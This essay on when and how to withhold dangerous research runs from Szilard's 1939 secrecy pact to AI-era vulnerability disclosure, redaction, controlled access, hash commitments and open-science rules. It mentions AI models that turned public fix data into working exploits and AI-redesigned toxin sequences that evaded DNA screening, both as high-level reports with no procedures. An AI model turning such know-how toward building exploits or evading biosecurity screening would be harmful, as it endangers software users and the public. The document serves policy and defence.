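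Szilard's friends now proposed a scheme that would have protected everyone's credit. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, editors would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington that had also seen neutrons agreed to withhold its future work.

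Joliot's team refused. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues expected a bomb to be many years away, if anyone ever built one. They doubted that every laboratory would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. In early April they cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported the Washington group's findings.

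Columbia then published as well. On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, which was high enough for a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) records that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later, and that a military project followed immediately. The French articles probably hastened this. But the possibility of a powerful bomb was already "common knowledge" in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, so the articles alone did not reveal the danger.

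One refusal was enough to defeat the scheme, as we would expect from the arithmetic. But the French expected someone else to break the pact, so they were not simply the most optimistic of several independent judges. Anyone who expects a pact to be broken has a reason to publish, even if they would prefer that everyone stay silent. A higher bar for publication would not have removed this reason, but a promise from someone the French trusted might have. Weart thinks they would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

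#### The American system of 1940

American physicists succeeded a year later, after war had begun in Europe. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded colleagues at the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to set up a committee on publication. Editors sent it any paper on fission, Breit consulted other specialists, and the editors held back whatever they thought might help an enemy. The committee had no legal power, but authors mostly complied. The journal recorded when each paper arrived, so authors kept their priority. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California, for example, sent two letters on plutonium to the *Physical Review* soon after discovering the element in December 1940. According to a review in Inference, the details stayed out of print until after the war.

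The system worked partly because nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*. A physicist who disagreed with Breit had few other places to publish. Each paper therefore needed roughly one decision, while the 1939 plan had needed one from every laboratory. The physicists most likely to refuse had also changed their minds or lost the chance. Joliot's team stopped publishing its most important work after the war began, and Germany occupied Paris in June 1940.

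The best-known paper that physicists withheld was about graphite. To sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi thought this absurd, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side.

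In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite too and concluded in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Many accounts therefore say Szilard's silence misled the Germans, who would have seen Bothe's mistake if they had read Fermi's figure. Bothe's error probably came from an impurity such as boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard had helped identify this problem in America by working with graphite manufacturers.

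However, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle also worked out in 1941 that boron was spoiling the graphite, and he told the army. The historian Mark Walker argues that German officials knew purer graphite would work but judged it too expensive compared with Norwegian heavy water. If so, they would have learned little they needed from Fermi's paper, though it might still have changed their estimate of graphite's value. Germany also lacked the scale of the American project, which Ord estimates employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak. No other nation came near that commitment during the war. Withholding the paper may have delayed the German project, but it is unlikely to have decided whether Germany got a bomb.

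Secrecy also slowed the people it was meant to protect. In 1941 British scientists sent the Americans a report showing that a uranium bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the Americans had spent two years without realising that such a bomb needs fast neutrons, which the British had already worked out. The American scientists learned of the report's findings only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

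Stopping publication also gave information away. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and the *Physical Review* had published the finding. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the best-known Americans in the field had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter may have mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British work. But he had inferred correctly, without any secret source, that the Americans were building a bomb.

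### Who may decide today

No physics journal now has the position that the *Physical Review* had in 1940. An author whom one journal rejects can submit to another or post a preprint the same day. Editors can still deny a paper their journal's prestige, and their referees may notice a danger the authors missed.

Authors know their results best and usually make the first decision about whether to publish. But their careers depend on publishing, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, adds that researchers rarely have training in assessing risk. Authors also outnumber every other kind of decision-maker, so the unilateralist's curse is strongest when they decide alone. An employer can forbid publication and compare several projects, but it may also profit from secrecy. Partnership on AI warns that companies might use social responsibility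 as a pretext for protecting their intellectual property.

Funders have the most influence before the work starts, when they can require a plan for handling dangerous results as a condition of the grant. Their conditions can also cause trouble. Partnership on AI imagines a team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose funder insists on publishing everything openly. For such cases, it suggests a pool of experts who would advise researchers under confidentiality agreements. Separate groups could then consult the same experts, though any group could ignore the advice.

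Governments can do more than advise, though they do not always choose to. The American biosecurity board that voted on the bird flu papers could only make recommendations. Even legal force has limits. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else, and the magazine ran its article. Governments are also tempted to classify too much. In autumn 1945 William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who opposed scientific secrecy, set out to determine how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. The War Department objected, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts.

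When employers or governments decide whether to publish, instead of individual authors, fewer parties decide independently, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. But employers and governments may have more to hide, so someone needs to check the decision, whoever makes it.

### A review committee with a public log

In July 2026 Navaie proposed such a check for AI safety research, as part of the code of practice mentioned earlier. Researchers who want to withhold something as dangerous would convene a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert in the subject. The members would sign a form that states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or limited sharing would be enough, how far the restriction goes, and when they will reconsider it. If any of this is missing, the committee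 should not approve the restriction.

A public log would record the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction, the date or condition for reconsidering it, and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone could challenge a restriction because it was too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the review date had passed. A new committee would then rule on the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

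The procedure does little against the unilateralist's curse. It begins only when somebody proposes to withhold a result, so the overconfident researcher whom the curse makes dangerous would publish without going before the committee. Outsiders can appeal against a restriction but not against a decision to publish. Sending all potentially hazardous papers to a committee could fix this, but each group would still have its own committee. If good committees cut each group's chance of wrongly publishing from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of twenty groups does so would fall from 64 to 18 percent, a large improvement but still far from safe. A single committee for the whole field would do better, as Breit's did.

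Navaie also gives no voting rule. If a restriction needs all three members to sign, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the committee would let dangerous material through 14 percent of the time. A majority rule would reduce this to less than 1 percent.

The log could make consultation easier by helping groups with the same result find one another. It could also help people like Flerov. He had to infer from two years of journals what he would have learned at once from a 1940 entry at Columbia that read "neutron measurements, withheld until the end of the war." Vaguer entries would be safer but harder to challenge.

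The procedure is much better suited to exposing self-serving secrecy. A drug company that wanted to hide embarrassing trial results, as SmithKline Beecham did, would have to write down who could misuse them and how, and find named people willing to sign. The review date would keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default. But the lead researcher sits on the committee, and Navaie does not say who chooses the other members. Where the necessary expertise is proprietary, a company's own safety team may replace the outside expert, although claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer. Challengers would also have to argue about material they had not seen.

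Nobody has yet tried the procedure. Navaie tested a different part of the code, a scoring scheme for published papers, and calls the code as a whole a proposal rather than a proven intervention. He expects laboratories that adopt it alone to fall behind competitors that do not, and he hopes that conferences, funders and regulators will require it. Conferences cannot impose it on a company that submits nothing to them, and such a company could keep even the existence of its results secret.

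## Delay, redaction, controlled access and sealed proof

Researchers who decide not to publish a dangerous result in full immediately can publish it later, publish only part of it, show it only to people they trust, or prove that they have it without revealing it. Google's group combined redaction with proof when it announced its circuits. These measures guard against different dangers, and some let outsiders check much more than others.

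### Delay

Computer-security researchers have the most experience with delay, and they argued over it for years. In the 1990s many of them practised full disclosure, posting new flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. They did this because companies had ignored private reports and because they thought users had a right to know what they were running. Companies preferred private disclosure, in which the researcher tells only the software's maker and the maker decides when to tell everyone else. In 2001, after a series of damaging internet worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called full disclosure "information anarchy" and blamed it for arming the people who wrote the worms.

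Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, settled on a compromise in which it gave each company 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details even if there was no fix. Its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting companies choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. A company that thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry, but the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws.

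Of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero had counted by July 2025, companies fixed 95.5 percent before the deadline. Over seven years, one company became 40 percent faster at responding to reports about the same product. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they cannot show how much companies would have improved without a deadline. Project Zero also concedes that some companies handled its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other people's bug reports.

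The deadline works only if companies believe the flaw will be published when it expires. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, which started a quarrel between the companies. Google's Project Zero then introduced a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. Tech Brew recalled the quarrel when Anthropic's AI models began finding flaws in bulk. The 90-day deadline was never universal. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, generally allowed 120 days and later set shorter limits for flaws that a company had already tried and failed to fix, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

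Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers. A real attack usually has to combine several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to complete one could find a substitute for the published flaw. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the team thought that few attackers were in the Goldilocks zone. AI has weakened this argument. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

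#### When other people find the same flaw

Delay protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Soon afterwards another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed with the distributors of Linux, a free operating system, to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw, and they published it within hours, before any distributor was ready. Two cases are too few to show how often flaws are rediscovered, but Anthropic also says, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that it is seeing more rediscovery.

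In November 2026 Google Project Zero replaced its *90+30 policy*, under which it had since 2021 waited up to 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's details, to give users time to install the fix. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that it will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, with few exceptions. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For now, the details of a flaw fixed 47 days after it was reported will come out on day 90 instead of day 77, unless the company asks for earlier publication.

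Whether a shorter deadline reduces harm depends on how companies respond. Take the earlier example of a flaw that costs $1 million a day from the time attackers learn of it until a fix arrives on day 90, but suppose that attackers are certain to find it by then, with each day equally likely. If the researcher waits for the fix before publishing, the expected damage is $45 million. A 30-day deadline cuts this to $5 million if it makes the company finish in 30 days. If the company still takes 90, the expected damage rises to $65 million, because publication on day 30 reveals the flaw to attackers who haven't already found it. The shorter deadline therefore reduces expected damage here only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of meeting it.

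That chance is probably much higher at a large company than among the volunteers who maintain free software. A deadline cannot help a maintainer who is already working every evening. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, thought Project Zero's new rules would add to the pressure on defenders and warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". A dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives an idea of the backlog. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. That figure is not fairly comparable with Project Zero's 95.5 percent, because many of the reports were recent, and no outside firm had checked 3,225 of them before they were sent, so some may be false alarms.

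Anthropic is nonetheless shortening its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. To compensate, the company promises in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers, include a draft fix where it can, and allow 14 extra days when a fix is under way. It has had trouble keeping to its existing deadline. Around June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without appearing on the dashboard, with 168 more due within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. This was considerate, but extensions may lead maintainers to stop believing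 in deadlines.

Project Zero refuses to vary its deadline with the severity of a flaw, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A worse flaw increases the harm from both publishing too early and waiting too long, so the best date may stay the same. Anthropic's two limits still make sense, because overworked maintainers need to know what to fix first. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that companies raised a related worry with the team. They feared that a harsh deadline would make them fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others.

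In June 2025, OpenAI instead left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default. It usually publishes a flaw only after the maker or maintainer consents. This is easier on volunteers but close to the private disclosure that Project Zero's researchers abandoned. Having more people to fix flaws may do more good than either policy. About 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched a shared response team for important open-source projects in June 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

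A researcher can also announce early that a flaw exists and save the details for later. Project Zero began doing this in July 2025, naming the product, its maker and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that a chip designer's fix protects nobody until phone makers have built it into their products and owners have installed the update. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Attackers learn little from such a notice, since all complicated software has flaws, but it becomes more useful to them as AI makes it easier to search a named product.

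### Redaction

Redaction lets researchers publish immediately and withhold only the dangerous part. It fails if readers can work out that part from the rest of the paper or from other public information.

Attackers have long worked out software flaws from their fixes. Anand did this for React, a popular tool for building websites, and with an AI model's help had a working attack in 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public reference numbers of some known flaws and of the changes that fixed them, and it wrote attacks without further help. Each such attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Silvanovich therefore treats the time between a fix and an attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect assumption. This is why Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for installing a fix. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a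 fix before publishing full details.

Project Zero gives another argument against redacting the details of a fixed flaw. Attackers will reconstruct the details because they have a target in mind, but a network administrator responsible for hundreds of programs doesn't have time to. Redaction may therefore hide the details only from defenders.

A redaction is harder to undo when there are more possibilities to check and each one is harder to test. If someone blacks out the last two digits of a phone number, a reader can find the right number in at most 100 calls. If a biologist writes that one of 100 altered proteins had a dangerous effect, but not which one, a reader may have to run 100 laboratory experiments that each take weeks. Redactions are usually harder to undo in biology than in software, where a computer can test a guess in seconds, but they will become easier to undo if AI gets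 better at predicting the results of experiments.

An attacker may also not need what the researchers removed. Anyone who repeated the drug-design experiment by Urbina and colleagues would get a different list of molecules, but that list might be just as useful to an attacker. Redaction works better when the missing information has no substitute, like the combination to a particular safe.

Readers of a redacted paper can check only the reasoning it still contains. When Carlini and colleagues published their report in April 2026, over 99 percent of the software flaws they had found were still unfixed. They described several without naming the software, and acknowledged that this made their claims hard to verify.

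### Controlled access

With controlled access, a few outsiders can see everything. The best-known recent example began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team sent its redesigned sequences to four such companies to test their screening, and virtually all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025). At a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, read the team's paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

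They followed his advice for two years. The group grew to include people who build and run screening software, so those who could repair the weakness learned of it first, as in coordinated disclosure. Screening DNA orders matters because it is a key point of control, at the stage where a design on a computer becomes a physical thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then the repaired programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work like the originals.

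WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the authors and the journal agreed to withhold some of the data and software. They placed this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that promotes safeguards for the life sciences. Researchers applying for access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and its biosecurity experts judge whether the need is legitimate. The material is in tiers, from summaries through sensitive data to the software itself, and successful applicants sign terms of use that include confidentiality. IBBIS can relax restrictions as dangers fade, or pass the material to another trusted body if it can no longer look after it.

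Tiered access lets outsiders check much more than redaction does. A statistician who doubts the 97 percent can ask for the data behind it without needing the software that produces new designs, which makes her request easier to grant. It also helps that IBBIS decides, because the authors might be tempted to refuse a critic, and Microsoft to refuse a competitor. But critics who are turned away have to trust those who were let in, and IBBIS will find it easier to vouch for a professor at a famous university than for a talented student in a country where it has no contacts.

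Controlled access also fails if one approved person leaks the material. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Project Zero normally refuses to share unfixed flaws with affected organisations because it has seen such arrangements increase the risk of leaks, slow down fixes, and admit some organisations and exclude others on inconsistent grounds. A confidentiality agreement lets IBBIS punish a leak but can't make the material secret again.

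Tight restrictions can hurt defenders too. Anthropic gave about 50 large organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws before attackers do. At first, participants had to keep their findings within the programme, even though a flaw in shared software can endanger companies that never joined. In May 2026, Anthropic let them share more widely (Quartz, 2026).

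### Sealed proof

Sealed proof shows only that someone had a result by a certain date, so it gives other people nothing to misuse. The sealed envelopes that French scientists have long left with their Academy of Sciences work this way. Joliot's group had refused to join Szilard's pact in the spring of 1939, but that October, soon after the war began, it deposited a sealed note on how to produce an unlimited chain reaction in uranium. The Academy opened the note after the war. This let the physicists keep their claim to priority without helping Germany.

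Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed envelope in February 1940. It contained work on the mathematics of random movement, such as the drift of a particle in water. He killed himself that June, at the age of 25, as German troops closed in. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, with his family's agreement, mathematicians found that he had anticipated parts of a theory that Kiyosi Itô of Japan began to publish in the 1940s. Doeblin's work wasn't dangerous, but his case shows that sealing a result can delay other people's research. Mathematicians who might have built on his work had to wait for Itô to publish, even though the envelope allowed historians to credit Doeblin 60 years later.

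The keeper of a sealed envelope could lose it, open it or lie about its date. Some early scientists avoided this by publishing their discoveries as anagrams. Robert Hooke printed the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" in 1676 and two years later rearranged them into a Latin sentence stating his law of springs. But one set of letters can make several sentences. Galileo announced an observation of Saturn in an anagram, and Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters, with one small error, into a claim that Mars has two moons. A dishonest author could have used the same ambiguity to change his claim after publishing the anagram.

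#### How a hash works

A hash is a digital fingerprint that removes nearly all of this ambiguity. A public formula, such as SHA-3, turns any file, however long, into a short string of letters and digits. To commit to a text without showing it, a researcher would:

1. write the text in a file and add a long string of random characters;
2. run the file through the formula and publish the resulting hash somewhere that records the date;
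3. keep the file secret and unchanged;
4. publish the file when the danger has passed, so that anyone can run it through the formula and compare the two hashes.

If a researcher changes even a comma in her file, its SHA-3 hash will be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, which keeps the text secret, or to find two files with the same hash, which stops her from swapping the text for another.

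The random characters prevent an attacker from finding the secret by guessing. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possibilities, and a computer with a good graphics card can hash them all within minutes until one matches. Adding random characters makes this hopeless because the attacker would have to guess them as well.

Anthropic used such commitments for unfixed flaws. The April report by Carlini and colleagues ends with 15 SHA-3 hashes of documents describing flaws and attacks, including some against web browsers and cryptography software. They promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. In a footnote they warned that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty". A reader can rule out empty files, because they all have the same SHA-3 hash and it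 is not on the list, but cannot rule out files full of nonsense.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by early November 2026. At first each entry has only a hash and a date. The company adds its estimate of the flaw's severity after telling the maintainer, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of the date needs an independent copy of the page, such as one saved by a web archive.

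#### Benchmarks with hidden answers

Hashes can also help test AI models for dangerous knowledge. Developers of a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, normally publish the answers so that anyone can mark a model's work. That is a bad idea if the questions are about weapons. In *Hashmarks* (2023), Paul Bricman proposed publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash.

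The tester must be able to compute the hash from the answer alone, so the authors cannot add secret random characters, and anyone can check a guess by hashing it. A thief who could think of twenty tools for opening a bicycle lock would no longer need weeks to test them, because he could hash all twenty names and see at once which was right. The authors can choose a deliberately slow formula, but this helps only when there are many possible answers. If each guess takes a second, ten billion guesses take about 317 years, but twenty take twenty seconds. The method therefore suits answers that are long and hard to guess. A model is also most likely to phrase these answers slightly differently, and a correct answer with a different spelling would count as wrong. The questions themselves remain public and can be an attention hazard.

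#### What a commitment cannot show

People who publish commitments can still hide their failures. Suppose a football tipster wants to look as if he can predict the winners of four cup finals. There are 16 possible combinations, so he publishes 16 hashes under different names and later opens only the correct one. A scientist could do the same with rival theories. Readers can guard against this by counting the unopened commitments too, but only if all the commitments are in one place. Anthropic's ledger helps because the company keeps withdrawn entries on the list, marked as withdrawn.

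A commitment also does not show that a result is true. Google's zero-knowledge proof did more than a hash could, because a computer can test a circuit, and the proof let outsiders confirm a claim about what the hidden circuits could do. Nobody knows how to write such a test for a claim that a new virus would spread between people, or that a method for controlling AI would work. For claims like these, outsiders cannot check the result until its owner opens the file, and they then have to check it like any other paper. If Wolfgang Gröbner had sealed his mistaken proof of the Jacobian conjecture in an envelope at the Academy, the envelope would have shown only that the proof existed by the date of the deposit.

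## Where withholding conflicts with open science

A researcher who seals, redacts or restricts a result may be breaking her funder's rules. Merton described sharing as a norm that scientists enforce on one another. Over the past two decades, governments, funders and journals have written much of that norm into policy under the name of open science, which means sharing papers, data, code and methods freely so that others can check and reuse them.

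### What the rules require

The *Recommendation on Open Science* (UNESCO, 2021), which 193 countries adopted, was the first international standard on the subject. It says that access to scientific knowledge should be as open as possible and that any restriction should be proportionate and justified. Acceptable grounds for restriction include national security, public order, privacy, intellectual property, and the protection of secret indigenous knowledge and endangered species, so a botanist need not publish the location of a rare orchid. Fear of misuse is not named as a ground, but a scientist worried that a finding could help someone make a weapon could cite national security or public order. The Recommendation also allows researchers to share restricted data with specific users and accepts that the need for a restriction can change over time.

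Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, requires research data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grant-holders must make their articles free to read as soon as they are published, but they may keep data closed for reasons such as security rules or commercial interests if they explain why in their data management plans.

In the United States, the White House science office told federal agencies in 2022 to end the twelve-month delay that many allowed before a funded article became free to read. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has required immediate free access since July 2025. Its data policy, in force since 2023, covers any data good enough to validate a finding, whether or not the researchers write an article about it. They must share the data when they publish or when the grant ends, whichever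 comes first, unless they have a legal, ethical or technical reason not to.

Open-access rules apply only to published articles, so a scientist who never submits one doesn't break them. The NIH data policy also covers unpublished work, so a biologist who drops an alarming project must still account for its data. None of these policies forbids withholding, but they make sharing the default and require a reason for every exception. Researchers usually write their data plans before they know what they will find.

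### Where the requirements clash with caution

In *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink examine open science practices in biology one at a time. They argue that openness makes most biological research safer, because reliable science produces better vaccines and drugs. Their concern is the small part of biology that could help someone make a disease worse. They divide the work of open science into making research accessible, letting others verify that the results came from the reported methods, and letting others reuse it. Withholding always reduces accessibility, so a good compromise has to preserve as much verification and legitimate reuse as it can.

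The hardest conflict is over code, data and detailed methods. Sharing these brings less skilled attackers into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Smith and Sandbrink point to design software that may reduce the need for laboratory expertise, and to large datasets on how mutations change a virus, which vaccine designers need. They also worry about step-by-step protocols, because these replace some of the tacit skill a novice would otherwise need. The developers of one virology protocol said it would help researchers from other backgrounds master the technique, which most scientists would count as a merit.

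Their remedy is to store the parts of a project separately, each with its own level of access. A dangerous dataset can have controlled access while its catalogue entry, with a permanent identifier, stays public and earns the dataset's creators citations. Medical researchers already work this way. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from British family doctors, screens applicants and reviews their study plans before granting access. Credit schemes still need to account for dangerous data. Some journals put a badge on papers with open data, and the badge's rules make an exception for private medical records held by an approved third party but do not mention dangerous data.

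Journal editors have occasionally kept a dangerous detail out of print, such as the gene sequence of a new botulinum toxin, but they cannot do this if the authors posted the manuscript as a preprint months earlier. In one analysis that Smith and Sandbrink cite, 68 percent of preprint servers did some screening. They also know of at least one paper that appeared on another server after a biology server refused it over public health concerns. The main medical server, medRxiv, had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it began accepting such work on the COVID-19 virus because people needed to know about new variants quickly. Pines (2021), in *Rising to the challenge*, credits preprints with speeding up the search for treatments.

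Under one proposal, if one large preprint server flags a paper, the others would wait until specialists have reviewed it. Suppose, for illustration, that five servers each catch 60 percent of dangerous papers, independently of one another. An author who submits a dangerous paper to each in turn has a 92 percent chance of getting it posted, because all five would refuse it only 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). If the first refusal binds the other servers, he gets only one attempt, and his chance falls to 40 percent. A harmless paper flagged by mistake would only be delayed. The agreement is realistic because there are few large servers, though it could not stop anyone from posting a file on a personal website.

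Preregistration means filing a dated plan for a study before starting it, so that researchers cannot later present a lucky finding as the one they were looking for. These plans are generally public, so a risky idea may reach readers a year or more before there are results to assess. Delaying publication of the plan can solve much of this problem, and the Open Science Framework, a popular registry, lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years. Smith and Sandbrink see preregistration mainly as an opportunity to assess the danger while the study can still be changed. A journal that reviews plans in advance could ask a biosecurity expert, as well as a statistician, to read them. The expert's report may also have to stay private, because it would explain how to misuse the work. Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that this approach is limited because worrying biological research tends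 to be exploratory, with aims that nobody can specify beforehand.

Replication is the hardest practice to reconcile with withholding, because repeating an experiment requires the details that the researchers left out. Checking the analysis is easier. Under "code only access", a critic sends her program to the data holder, who runs it and returns the output. She can find an arithmetic mistake this way without seeing the data. But if the original team mislabelled its samples, every analysis of the data will carry the error, and only a new experiment would reveal it. Smith and Sandbrink also suggest releasing simulated data or a low-risk subset, which would let critics test the code but not detect mislabelled samples. Replicating a dangerous experiment therefore depends on a second laboratory that has both the restricted details and suitable facilities.

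Most of these proposals need someone to judge the risk before publication. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* likewise recommends review before authors submit a manuscript, agreed criteria for redaction and delay, and tiered access with a record of who viewed which data. Smith and Sandbrink think the shortage of qualified reviewers may be the main obstacle.

### AlphaFold 3: a paper without its code

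In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the program's code, although the journal normally expects authors to provide code that is central to their claims. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Readers got a detailed outline of the algorithm and a free website where each user could make ten predictions a day. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could try a new drug candidate on it.

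Biologists had expected DeepMind to release the code, as it had for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. They objected that the limits made it impossible to verify the paper's broad claims and that other groups would waste months rebuilding the program from the outline. One of the organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

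His complaint was serious because users cannot tell from a predicted structure whether it is right. Confirming one in the laboratory can take months, so users need to know how often the program is right in general. They can find out by running it on many structures it has not seen before. At ten predictions a day, a test on 1,000 structures takes 100 days. Outsiders could not run the test at all on new drug-like molecules, which mattered most to many users. The website allowed plenty of reuse but little verification. Smith and Sandbrink had recommended hosted access of this general kind, and AlphaFold 3 shows that such access satisfies open science only if outsiders can use it to test the main claims.

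DeepMind's reasons were mixed. It had consulted outside experts on biosecurity, among other subjects, and *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers biosecurity when it decides about code. But Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, also said the company had to avoid compromising Isomorphic's drug business. Either reason could explain the ban on new small molecules, because a program that models drugs may also model poisons.

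Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the program for non-commercial use, but academics had to ask Google for the trained parameters needed to run it. These terms excluded companies but not academics. Commercial interests explain this much better than biosecurity does, since someone who wants to poison people is no more likely to work for a drug company than for a university. By the time of the release, several groups, including Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery, had built their own versions. As with Google's quantum circuits, this took competitors only months.

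### The 722 manuscripts: proofs without the prover

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model but did not release the model itself. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company said the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. The claimed results include a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

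If the model's proof is written in Lean, a proof-checking language, anyone can have a computer check every step without access to the model or trust in OpenAI. The computer only checks the proof against the formal statement, so people still have to read that statement and decide whether it means what it should. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, the claim would become trivial and Lean would accept the proof. At an October summit, 32 mathematicians recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the work (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

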